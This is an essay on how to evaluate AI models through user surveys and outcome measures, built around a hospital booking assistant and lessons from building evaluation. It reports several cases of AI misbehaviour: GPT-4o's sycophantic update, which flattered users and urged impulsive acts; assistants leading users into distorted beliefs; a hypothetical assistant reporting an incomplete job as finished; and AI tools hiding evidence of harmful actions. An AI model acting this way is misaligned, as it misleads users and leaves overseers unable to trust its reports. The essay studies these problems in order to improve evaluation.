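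The hospital would face the same temptation. Minutes per completed booking leaves out everyone who gave up, so an assistant that drives away people with complicated requests will look faster. Minutes per patient who tried to book would include the people who gave up. It is safest to choose the baseline and the unit before seeing any results, and to publish at least one comparison that the operator would not have picked.

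### Turning concerns into measurements

Two related proposals from 2026 try to turn concerns about AI, such as a patient's worry that "people rely on it too much", into something that can be counted. The first, *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), was written for a 2026 conference whose proceedings are dated 2027. It sets out six stages: find out what matters to people in the setting, design the tests, run them, analyse the results, explain them to those who must decide, and keep monitoring.

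Schwartz and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a school chatbot. School leaders, teachers and the community worry about over-reliance, which the evaluators define as teachers and students leaving their own decisions and judgements to the chatbot. The evaluators then look for behaviour that would show it, such as how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against what the class is supposed to learn. They can count the checks and compare them with the chatbot's transcripts and the students' quiz results. Afterwards, they monitor the school to see whether the pattern changes. Anyone who doubts the final number can trace it back to the original worry.

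The procedure lets evaluators recruit more people who don't use AI than their share of the population and then give their answers extra weight. Statisticians normally weight an oversampled group back down to its true share, so the extra weight would be a choice to favour non-users and would need a justification. Non-users are also not necessarily the people affected by others' use of AI. A teacher who avoids chatbots may be entirely unaffected by them, while a student who uses them every day may suffer because a classmate's chatbot wrote a better essay.

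FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation at Virginia State University, plans to do this kind of work on a large scale. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a "testing sandbox" in which thousands of people would carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems while automated scripts run through the same tasks. Participants would report what happened after they got an answer, rather than rate which of two answers was better. They would say whether they noticed an error, corrected it, passed it on, or gave up and went back to their old method. FRAME would then publish indicators in six groups, from how many people use a system to its effects on culture and society.

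The distinction between raters and reporters is valuable, and would suit patients well. Schwartz and Waters also rightly point out that a manager can't tell from an "11% hallucination rate" (the share of answers containing invented facts) what it is 11% of, or for whom. But the people "outside the stack" whom FRAME is mainly meant to serve are leaders of the organisations that deploy AI, and sponsoring organisations would help design the tasks. Users would supply most of the evidence without necessarily choosing the questions. CIRCLE gives communities more say in choosing them. Sandbox volunteers also differ from hospital patients, who may be frightened, in pain or down to their last option.

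Neither proposal has yet been shown to lead to better decisions. Schwartz and colleagues report no trial of CIRCLE, and their school example is an illustration. They accept that their approach is slower and more expensive than automated testing and may be beyond many individual teams. FRAME's infrastructure is still in development, and its main example is a hypothetical transport company. A hospital could adopt the easiest part, which is to record whose concern each number it collects is meant to address.

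### A list for a hospital

For an assistant that books hospital appointments, the list might look like the table below. Each question covers something the party is in a good position to know. Patients who booked at the desk, for example, can say how long they waited but perhaps nothing about the assistant. The table also includes the booking staff. The biases are guesses that need checking, so they are not grounds for discounting anyone in advance.

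| Party | What only it can know | Question for it | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which faults its own tests found before each version of the model went live | Which version handled our bookings each week, and what was wrong with it? | Judges the model by its own published aims, and wants to keep the customer |
| Operator (the hospital) | Why it chose the assistant and the instructions it gave | What did you tell the assistant to put first, and what else could you have bought? | Chose the assistant, so may count savings and overlook patients who gave up |
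| User | What they were trying to get, and why they didn't phone | Did you get the appointment you needed? | May reward a polite conversation, and may not know a better slot existed |
| Captive user | What it took to get through with no other route | What did you have to do to get an appointment, and did anyone help you? | May blame the assistant for the lack of choice, or fear that complaining will affect their care |
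| Bystander (a patient who booked at the desk) | What the wait did to their health, work or family | How long did you wait, and what did the wait cost you? | May blame the assistant for a shortage of doctors, or never suspect it at all |
| Booking staff | The repairs they make without recording them | Which bookings did you have to correct last week? | See mostly the failures, and may fear for their jobs |

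## Choosing when to ask

A patient who has just booked an appointment through a hospital's assistant can say whether the conversation went smoothly, but she doesn't yet know whether it booked the right doctor. Her verdict may change after she sees the doctor, and again after a year of using the assistant. People who evaluate buildings face the same difficulty, so they usually wait before asking occupants.

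### Why building evaluators wait

POE has no fixed waiting period. The Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies' *Post-Occupancy Evaluations for Affordable Housing Design* (2026) specifies only that people have used the building "for a period of time". In practice, the wait is often about a year. An evaluator at the American architecture firm Payette generally returns after a year because by then the occupants have settled in, the owner has a year of operating data, and the building is running more or less as intended. A year also covers every season, which matters because staff who are comfortable in May may be freezing in January, and some faults appear only in the first heatwave. By this standard, GSA surveyed the San Francisco Federal Building too early.

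Waiting also means that people put up with faults that someone could have fixed in the first month. One solution is to ask a few questions often and run a longer study occasionally. Resources for Community Development, a non-profit housing developer in California, sends a short "pulse" survey to residents across its properties and studies some buildings in more depth. At Ohlone Gardens, a block of 57 apartments, the pulse survey showed high satisfaction. The deeper study, which surveyed 30% of households, still led the developer to conclude that it should probably divide shared space into more, smaller rooms.

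### Green offices after the first year

*Influence of factors unrelated to environmental quality on occupant satisfaction* (Schiavon and Altomonte, 2014) examines whether the appeal of a green building depends on how long people have worked there. It uses 21,477 responses to the CBE survey from 144 buildings, 65 of them certified under LEED, an American rating scheme for green buildings. Overall, occupants of LEED buildings rated their building only 0.01 points higher on the survey's seven-point scale than other occupants did. The result was different when Schiavon and Altomonte separated people who had spent less than a year at their current workspace from those who had been there longer.

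| Average rating in LEED buildings minus average rating elsewhere | Under a year (1,864 people) | Over a year (3,859 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Building overall | +0.59 | +0.12 |
| Workspace overall | +0.63 | +0.05 |
| Visual privacy | +0.99 | -0.26 |
| Sound privacy | +0.74 | -0.31 |
| Building cleanliness | +0.82 | +0.85 |

Schiavon and Altomonte also calculated effect sizes, using a correlation that runs from 0 (no relationship between building type and rating) to 1. They treated anything below 0.20 as negligible. Among occupants in their first year, the effect was 0.22 for the building overall and 0.23 for the workspace, which indicates a small preference for LEED buildings. Among longer-standing occupants, the effects were negligible, at 0.06 and 0.03.

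One explanation they offer is excitement about a new workplace, and they mention the Hawthorne effect, the disputed idea that a change in people's surroundings temporarily improves how they feel and perform. But if excitement were the only cause, every rating should rise and then fall back, and the advantage in cleanliness didn't fade. The reversal on privacy looks more like learning, since people may need months at an open desk to discover how much it matters that colleagues can see their screens and hear their calls.

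The evidence is suggestive at best. The survey compared different people at one moment instead of following the same people from their first month to their second year. Schiavon and Altomonte also had no information on time at the workspace for 73% of the responses, and the rest seem unusual, because combining the two columns gives LEED buildings an advantage of roughly 0.27 points, compared with 0.01 in the full data. An evaluator should record how long each respondent has been in a building, but shouldn't rely on these figures to predict how fast enthusiasm fades.

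### Why scores drift

Satisfaction can change even if the building or the assistant stays the same. Novelty makes early scores too high (or too low, if people dislike change). Adaptation raises later scores for a good reason, because people learn to get more out of what they have. The Nebraska office workers who had never adjusted their floor vents could have made themselves more comfortable by learning to adjust them, and patients may learn which words get them to the right clinic.

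Lowered expectations also raise later scores without making people better off. A patient who has given up hope of seeing a doctor this week may call a three-week wait "fine". Finally, dissatisfied people may leave before the survey, which raises the average even though nobody has changed their mind.

An evaluator can partly separate the reasons satisfaction changes over time by asking for facts alongside ratings. If patients become more satisfied and complete their bookings faster, they have probably adapted. If their satisfaction rises but bookings take just as long and go wrong just as often, lowered expectations are more likely. Comparing newcomers with experienced users in the same month helps detect novelty effects. To detect departures, the evaluator needs a list of everyone who started.

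Survey results can change a lot when dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 1,000 patients start using a hospital's assistant, and over six months 400 of them become dissatisfied and go back to the phone. Of the 600 who stay, 540 are satisfied. A survey of current users will show 90% satisfaction (540 of 600), but the figure for everyone who started is 54% (540 of 1,000). If the hospital had also surveyed users just before the 400 left, it would have found 54% then and 90% later, and might have mistaken the rise for a real improvement.

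Usually the hospital won't know why people left, and some will have moved away or recovered. If it knows nothing about the 400, the share of starters who were satisfied could be anywhere from 54%, if all 400 were dissatisfied, to 94%, if none were. Even a small follow-up narrows this range considerably. If the hospital reached a random 100 of the leavers and 20 had been satisfied, its best estimate would be that 80 of the 400 were satisfied, which would bring the share for all starters to 62%.

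Hospitals are harder to compare when some users can't leave. A second hospital with the same assistant and equally unhappy patients, but no phone line, would keep its 400 dissatisfied users and score 54%, while the hospital with the phone line would score 90%. Low turnover can therefore make a survey more complete without meaning that people are happy. Ohlone Gardens has very little turnover, so its current residents include most of the people who ever lived there, but tenants of affordable housing may also have few other places to go.

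### Novelty in conversations with a chatbot

The best evidence on novelty in AI systems comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The study randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of the same model that differed in warmth. The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings and showed interest in the user, while the colder ones were more impersonal. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

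In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the other half from people growing to like the cold ones. People rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones, either at the start or later.

Participants' liking for the AI and their attachment to it also diverged. Those with a warm version reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically use to train models overestimate how much people will approve of this kind of warmth in the long run.

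For tasks like booking an appointment, it seems broadly right to ask about usefulness early and charm later, but this may not hold for personal matters. When participants discussed emotional topics instead of politics, their ratings of helpfulness fell steadily over the month.

### Before and after acting on advice

Users sometimes change their verdict because they find out how things turned out. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what they call disempowerment, which occurs when an assistant leads people to hold false beliefs, or to make judgements or take actions that don't fit their own values. The four researchers, two of whom were at Anthropic, analysed about 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer site from one week in December 2025.

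AI models did the classification. A small model first discarded conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of three risks: distorted beliefs, handing over moral judgements and handing over personal decisions. Where the risk was at least moderate, it also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret. In a comparison with human graders, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of theirs. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe".

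Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for personal decisions. Mild cases occurred in an estimated 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The larger model detected signs of actual harm to beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to actions in 0.018%. These rates may be underestimates, because someone who regrets taking advice may not return to the same conversation to say so.

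Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than average. But the share was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values on the assistant's advice, or to have adopted its moral judgements. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and immediately regretted it.

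The study compared different conversations and did not ask the same person twice, so it is only weak evidence that people change their minds after seeing the results. The lower ratings are also partly a product of the method, because the model used regret as one sign of actual harm, and people who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs up. People who rate conversations may be unusual as well. Still, it would be unwise to treat a rating at the end of a conversation as a verdict on advice the user hasn't yet tried. A hospital could ask one question when the patient books and another the day after the appointment.

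Asking later doesn't always help. Users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still gave more thumbs up than average. They apparently hadn't noticed anything wrong, and they might have been just as pleased if surveyed a month later.

### From a month to a year

Many of the longer studies concern loneliness. In an influential early one from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the study, but they also socialised slightly less. Those who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent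 on it at the end, even after adjusting for how lonely and dependent they were at the start.

Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, and they acknowledge that holidays or the season could therefore explain the average changes. This is a serious possibility, since loneliness also fell in the control group of the week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), although it was significantly lower after talking to the chatbot on four of the seven days. That analysis also included only people who completed all seven days, so it left out anyone who quit because they disliked the chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a stronger design, in which people either talked to the companion chatbot Replika or played word games for three weeks, and the researchers checked four weeks later whether they were still doing so.

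Two studies from 2026 followed people for about a year. In one of them, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who were still heavily engaged had somewhat lower well-being, even allowing for their well-being at the start, and spent less time with others in person. But the researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, so they can't say whether using the chatbot reduced that time or people turned to the chatbot because they already saw less of their friends.

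Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their participants, mostly because people had stopped using the website that recruited them. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers used each person's first answers to estimate their chance of returning, and adjusted for it, but no such correction can account for differences that nobody measured. Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbot. The researchers rightly kept them in the main analysis, showing that a study can retain people who leave the product.

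The other year-long study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, covered more than 2,000 adults in four countries. The researchers surveyed them four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Using chatbots more for company predicted more loneliness later when loneliness was measured by a single question about emotional isolation, but not when it was measured by a broader set of questions about social connection. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

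Short studies of chatbots have found benefits and year-long studies have linked them to harm, but the length of use may not explain the contrast. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports temporary relief from loneliness in short experiments, and better well-being among students after six weeks with a wellness app. The short studies were mostly experiments that told people to use a chatbot, while the year-long ones observed people who had chosen to. They also tested different products. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, and only a much longer experiment would show how much of it comes from time.

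### When the model changes during the study

During a longer experiment, developers would also be more likely to replace their models. Zhang and colleagues couldn't find out whether Character.AI had changed its models or its rules during their study, so their two surveys may have covered different products. Some versions last only days, like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users too much.

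Suppose a hospital surveys its patients in January and December, and the developer replaces the model in June. In December, patients are judging both the model they remember and the one they have now. The update may also undo their adaptation, because phrases that used to work no longer do, and start a new period of novelty. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long study in which a technical reset erased a chatbot's memory of one participant and changed the chatbot's gender. She felt she had "lost [her] bestie". Her opinion after the reset was partly about that loss, which a new user would not have felt.

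Even a developer with access to its own records may be unable to tell what an update did. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a risk of disempowerment became more common in Claude's user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around the time Anthropic released two new models. But the increase continued for months rather than happening all at once, and users may have changed too, for example by becoming more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models may also have drawn fewer complaints about simple mistakes, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of the feedback.

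Evaluators have at least four ways to deal with updates:

| Remedy | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Record the model version with every answer and report each version separately | Which product people were judging | Everyone may switch on the same day, so the effect of the update is mixed up with everything else that changed |
| Send a few questions every month to a new random sample | Sudden jumps after an update | Misses people who have left, unless the sample comes from a list of everyone who started |
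| Question the same panel of people repeatedly | Whether individuals change their minds | People drop out, and those who remain become more experienced than ordinary users |
| Keep a randomly chosen group on the old version | What the update itself caused | The developer may retire the old version, or it may be unsafe to keep |

A hospital can separate the effect of an update from other changes over time by surveying patients on the old and new versions at the same time. Suppose 70% of patients are satisfied before the update. A month later, satisfaction is 78% among patients who got the new version and 75% among those who kept the old one. Without the second group, the hospital might credit the update with all 8 points, but 5 of them would have come anyway. With 500 patients in each group, the remaining 3-point difference could easily be chance. Detecting it reliably would take about 3,000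 in each.

In a booking system, patients on the old and new versions also compete for the same appointments, so if the new version takes the early slots faster, patients on the old one will wait longer than before. The comparison would then exaggerate the update's benefit, because part of the gap would be harm to patients on the old version. Randomly assigning whole clinics with separate appointment books would avoid most of this.

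Keeping patients on an old version for a year would be hard to justify if the new one fixed a dangerous fault. A delay of a few weeks is easier to defend for ordinary updates, which many organisations could introduce in stages anyway. The cheaper remedies work well alongside such a delay. Schwartz and colleagues recommend planning for dropouts before a study begins and collecting no more data than necessary afterwards, so that monitoring doesn't become surveillance.

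The hospital could log the version behind each booking, send three questions a month to a random sample of everyone who has ever tried the assistant, and follow a panel of a few hundred patients through a full winter. It would need the developer to report model changes, which is easiest to arrange before signing the contract.

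## Testing what users say against what happened to them

Asking patients at the right moment doesn't guarantee that their answers are true. A patient may believe that a hospital's booking assistant saved her time when it made booking take ten minutes longer, or that it failed her when it found the only free appointment that week. An evaluator can check some answers against records or experiments, but has no better source than the patient for others, such as whether the assistant was rude.

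### Setting answers beside instruments

A diagnostic post-occupancy evaluation, in Preiser's sense, compares occupants' answers with physical measurements. If the two agree, both become more believable. If they disagree, the evaluator has to work out whether the fault lies with the answers, the measuring instrument or the standard for what counts as acceptable.

Healey (2013), in *Unforgivable*, studied an office in Brisbane where the standard seems to have been wrong. On a winter day she measured temperature, humidity and air speed while 16 people in the open-plan area answered questions about how they felt. The temperature stayed between 19.2 and 22.4°C, within the range of 19.2 to 26.2°C in which the model she used predicted that at least 80% of people would be comfortable. By that prediction, about three of the 16 might have objected. Nine found the conditions unacceptable, and most of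 them wanted to be warmer.

Comfort is a feeling, so the nine could hardly be mistaken about it, though a manager with only a thermometer would have told the staff that nothing was wrong. The measurements showed that the model did not fit this office, perhaps because people counted having to put on a jumper as a discomfort in itself. One cool day with 16 people is little evidence of how well the model fits elsewhere. If the staff had complained that the cold was damaging their computers, the thermometer would have been better evidence than their complaints.

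### The forgiveness score

One person's answers can also conflict with each other. An occupant may give poor marks to the temperature, the air and the noise, and still call the building comfortable. Leaman and Bordass (2007), in *Are users more tolerant of ‘green’ buildings?*, turned this gap into a number they call forgiveness:

**Forgiveness = overall comfort ÷ mean of the ratings for summer temperature, winter temperature, summer air, winter air, lighting and noise**

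Suppose the staff of an office rate those six items, on a scale from 1 to 7, at 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1, 4.8 and 4.2. The mean is 4.2. If they rate overall comfort at 4.6, the forgiveness score is 4.6 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.10. The score doesn't measure how good the office is. A much less comfortable office, with 2.2 for overall comfort and a mean of 2.0 for the six items, would also score 1.10.

Leaman and Bordass had surveys from 177 British buildings, about half of them designed with environmental goals. The average forgiveness score was 1.09, with naturally ventilated buildings averaging 1.15 and air-conditioned ones 1.05. The green buildings did significantly better than conventional ones on 10 of the 12 general questions, which covered things like overall comfort, health and image. The two groups differed on only 8 of the 21 detailed questions, and some of those differences favoured the conventional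 buildings, which had less glare from the sun and less background noise.

Leaman and Bordass tentatively concluded that people tolerate more in green buildings. They suggest that occupants make allowances when they like the design, understand how it is supposed to work and get problems fixed quickly. However, the British buildings they studied were not a random sample, and the green ones tended to be newer, which may have helped their scores for design and image. Deuble and de Dear (2012), in *Green occupants for green buildings*, found that people with stronger environmental concerns were more willing to overlook poor conditions, but left open which caused which.

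"Forgiveness" is also only one possible explanation of the score. The formula weights all six items equally, but occupants may not. If the staff in the example cared about lighting as much as the other five items combined, their weighted average would be 4.44, and an overall rating of 4.44 would produce a score of 1.06 with no forgiveness involved.

Healey's Brisbane office also scored 1.06, higher than 62% of the Australian buildings in the same database. In interviews, the staff were exasperated, although they might have seemed a clear example of tolerant occupants because they worked for an environmental agency in a building with a five-star green rating. The air conditioning kept breaking down, most often in summer, and some of them no longer liked green buildings at all.

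A hospital could calculate a similar score for its assistant by dividing overall satisfaction by the mean of the ratings for speed, accuracy and ease of use. It would need a benchmark from other assistants, since a score slightly above 1 may be normal. A score above that benchmark would be a reason to investigate. It would be reassuring if patients were overlooking mistakes because receptionists corrected them within the hour, but not if they were doing so because the assistant was charming. The more dependable lesson from Leaman and Bordass is that general questions produce more favorable answers than specific ones, so a survey needs both.

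### What users are in a position to know

*User Needs and Expectations* (Leaman, 2002) describes the typical building occupant as someone who has little interest in architecture and wants to get on with the job. After about 150 building studies, Leaman found that people were happiest where conditions were comfortable and somebody responded quickly when things went wrong. Occupants are good informants about interruptions, delays and awkward controls because they meet them every day.

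Users are less reliable when a question requires a comparison. Leaman's surveys ask people how much their building raises or lowers their productivity, and the answers range from a loss of about 20% in the worst buildings to a gain of about 15% in the best. These answers correlate strongly with reported comfort (0.73 in air-conditioned buildings and 0.79 in others), but both come from the same questionnaire, so someone who likes the building may simply rate both highly. Healey compares the productivity question to an "uncalibrated instrument". To answer it accurately, an office worker would have to know how much she would have done in a different building.

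Users of AI have the same difficulty, because they normally do each task only once, either with AI or without it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested people's expectations with 24 small tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming five Olympic medallists. One group predicted how long the tasks would take. Others did them with or without a chatbot, as assigned at random.

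| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People knew roughly how long they took on their own but misjudged their time with AI, where just writing the prompt took an average of 48.7 seconds. The actual saving of 7.5 seconds could have been due to chance, and AI made people slower on the easier tasks.

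Different people made the predictions and did the tasks, so these figures show mistaken expectations but not whether anyone misremembered. Yu and colleagues ran a further experiment to see whether experience would correct those expectations, and found that it made them worse. People who had just done two tasks with AI were less inclined than others to think that working alone was faster, and they chose AI for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% among people who had started on their own.

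### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Experienced professionals can make the same mistake about work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools.

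Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

The 19% also came from self-reports, because the programmers recorded their own time on each task. They seem to have been good at this, and even their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. They went wrong only in estimating the difference that AI made, which METR could calculate from their records by comparing the two randomly chosen sets of tasks. A hospital could likewise ask patients how long a booking took, then compare those who used the assistant with those who phoned, ideally after assigning them at random. It would learn much less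 by asking patients whether the assistant saved them time.

The slowdown estimate is out of date. It had a wide margin of error (2% to 39%) and involved tools from the first half of 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the original group and 4% less for the newcomers, although both margins of error included zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, and its *February 2026 progress report* describes recent models as causing "material acceleration".

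METR had trouble measuring the gain because programmers no longer wanted to give up AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting jobs that would take him 20 hours alone but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI probably helped most. In this case, the enthusiasts who stayed away may have judged the gain more accurately than the trial measured it.

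The programmers also had some idea where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and found a speedup of 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% on all tasks. So it seems reasonable to rely on users to say which tasks an assistant helps with most, but not how much it helps.

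Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Both could be true, since people may use AI for quick jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as building an unnecessary dashboard. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

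### An update that users liked

The programmers were wrong about AI even though nobody had designed it to mislead them. A different problem arises when developers train a model on the same opinions they later use to judge it. This happened in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

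OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that adding this signal and making other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

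The update then went through the usual checks before release:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests for release measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.
- A small number of ChatGPT users tried the new version, and their ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it.
- Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style, and did not explicitly identify flattery as the problem.

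OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the release "the wrong call" and promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests look good.

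Thumbs-up clicks helped to train the model and were also one of the measures in the user test, so the test was likely to miss any fault that training on them had encouraged. A developer who adjusts an assistant until more people click thumbs-up may have made it more useful or merely more pleasing, and the clicks alone don't show which. An evaluator should therefore find out which feedback a developer trained on and look for other evidence.

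The expert testers had only a vague suspicion, and user feedback helped expose the problem after release, so the case doesn't simply show that the experts were right and the users wrong. Time may explain part of the difference. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The Claude users who approved of risky advice until they had acted on it made a similar mistake. The evidence about GPT-4o all comes from OpenAI's own account, which gives no figures from the user test.

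### Tutors, opinions and exam results

Education is a good field for comparing opinion with outcome, because schools already measure what students have learned. Four randomised trials of AI tutoring from 2026 got quite different results. Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI ran one in Sierra Leone (Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026)), and Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let lecturers design their own tools. The other two are Oreopoulos and Low (2026), *One Click Away*, and Liu and colleagues (2026), *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...*

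| Trial | Setting | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,763 students at 12 schools in Sierra Leone, with teachers leading the sessions | +0.26 standard deviations in maths |
| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 middle schools in Tennessee, using Khan Academy with an AI tutor | Small gains, much like those from Khan Academy without the tutor |
| Liu and colleagues | Courses taught by 30 instructors at one US university | -0.37 standard deviations in final grades, among sections of the same course |
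| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students at 19 universities | +0.26 to +0.32 standard deviations, mostly in supervised exams |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The trials tested different tools on different students, so there is no single effect of "AI tutoring" to check students' opinions against.

In Sierra Leone, students were enthusiastic about the tutor and their results improved. Teachers told Google that students rushed to class and pressed for more time with it. But the students who were already good at maths gained most. By a rough calculation from Google's figures, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while a student one standard deviation below gained only about 0.06. A teacher could not have seen that difference by watching an excited class. In Tennessee, students seldom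 used the tutor. That was a kind of verdict, but it's hard to tell whether the tutor was bad or the students just didn't want to do extra maths.

Li and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. Exam results rose, but the official course evaluations did not. The estimated change in satisfaction was -0.11 standard deviations, and the margin of error ruled out a rise of more than 0.10. In a separate survey of the classes with AI, 16 times as many students said the tools had improved their education as said they had made it worse.

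So the students were right when asked about AI, but a university that looked only at its course evaluations would have concluded that nothing had changed. However, the survey went only to classes that had the tools, and 41% of the students answered. Students with a useless tutor might have praised it just as much. The survey was also anonymous, so nobody could check whether the students who praised the tools were the ones who learned more.

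A student may notice that homework has become easier without knowing whether she could do it alone. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) illustrates this problem with a game in which players try to hold as many discs as possible. Players did better with AI help but had no reliable advantage once the help was removed. Their estimates of their own success correlated at 0.41 with their scores, so they had some idea of how they were doing. But those who scored higher with AI tended to score lower without it. A smooth session with a tutor is therefore weak evidence of learning, and the remedy is to test people without AI, as Li and colleagues did.

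### Faults that leave nothing to notice

An exam can expose a lack of learning, but users never find out about some faults. For example, an assistant may finish most of a job and omit from its report what stopped it from doing the rest.

Suppose a hospital asks an assistant to move 200 appointments from a clinic that is closing, but the file for one doctor is missing. The assistant moves 185 and reports that it has finished. The manager and the 185 patients are pleased. The other 15 patients learn of the mistake when they arrive at the clinic and find it locked. A satisfaction survey on the day of the move would not reveal the mistake, because the people answering it would have no reason to suspect one.

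Users can also miss cheating, because an assistant that fakes a result can look the same as one that did the work. In its survey of technical workers, METR also collected instances of AI tools taking harmful actions and trying to hide the evidence, but did not have the capacity to analyse them. The workers could report only the instances they had noticed.

To find its own rate, the hospital would have to check finished work against something the assistant didn't write, such as the appointment book. This needn't take long, because if 1% of bookings contain a hidden fault, a random check of 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

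Users can also report help they never received. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people worked with a sham AI that gave no assistance. Most said they had noticed its support, and they generally spoke well of it. But they rated the system no easier to use than the version without the supposed AI, so their comments were more misleading than their ratings.

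### The objection that this is paternalistic

If a competent adult says that an assistant serves her well, an evaluator who reports that it doesn't may seem paternalistic. She knows what she wants, and he is replacing her idea of what is good for her with his own.

METR's first trial gives this objection some support. After it ended, 69% of the programmers kept using the AI code editor that had apparently slowed them down. Some said work took less effort with AI, though others noticed no difference. Becker and colleagues thought it unlikely that people kept using the editor solely because they misjudged their speed. METR chose to measure speed, but a programmer can reasonably prefer two relaxed hours of work to 100 strenuous minutes.

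But the programmers had also said that they were faster, which was a factual claim. They can keep using the editor after being corrected, and they now know how much it slows them down. One way to respect users while checking their answers is to show them the result and ask again. If a programmer still prefers the editor, her verdict is better informed and should stand as a judgment of her own experience. If she changes her mind, her first verdict depended on the error.

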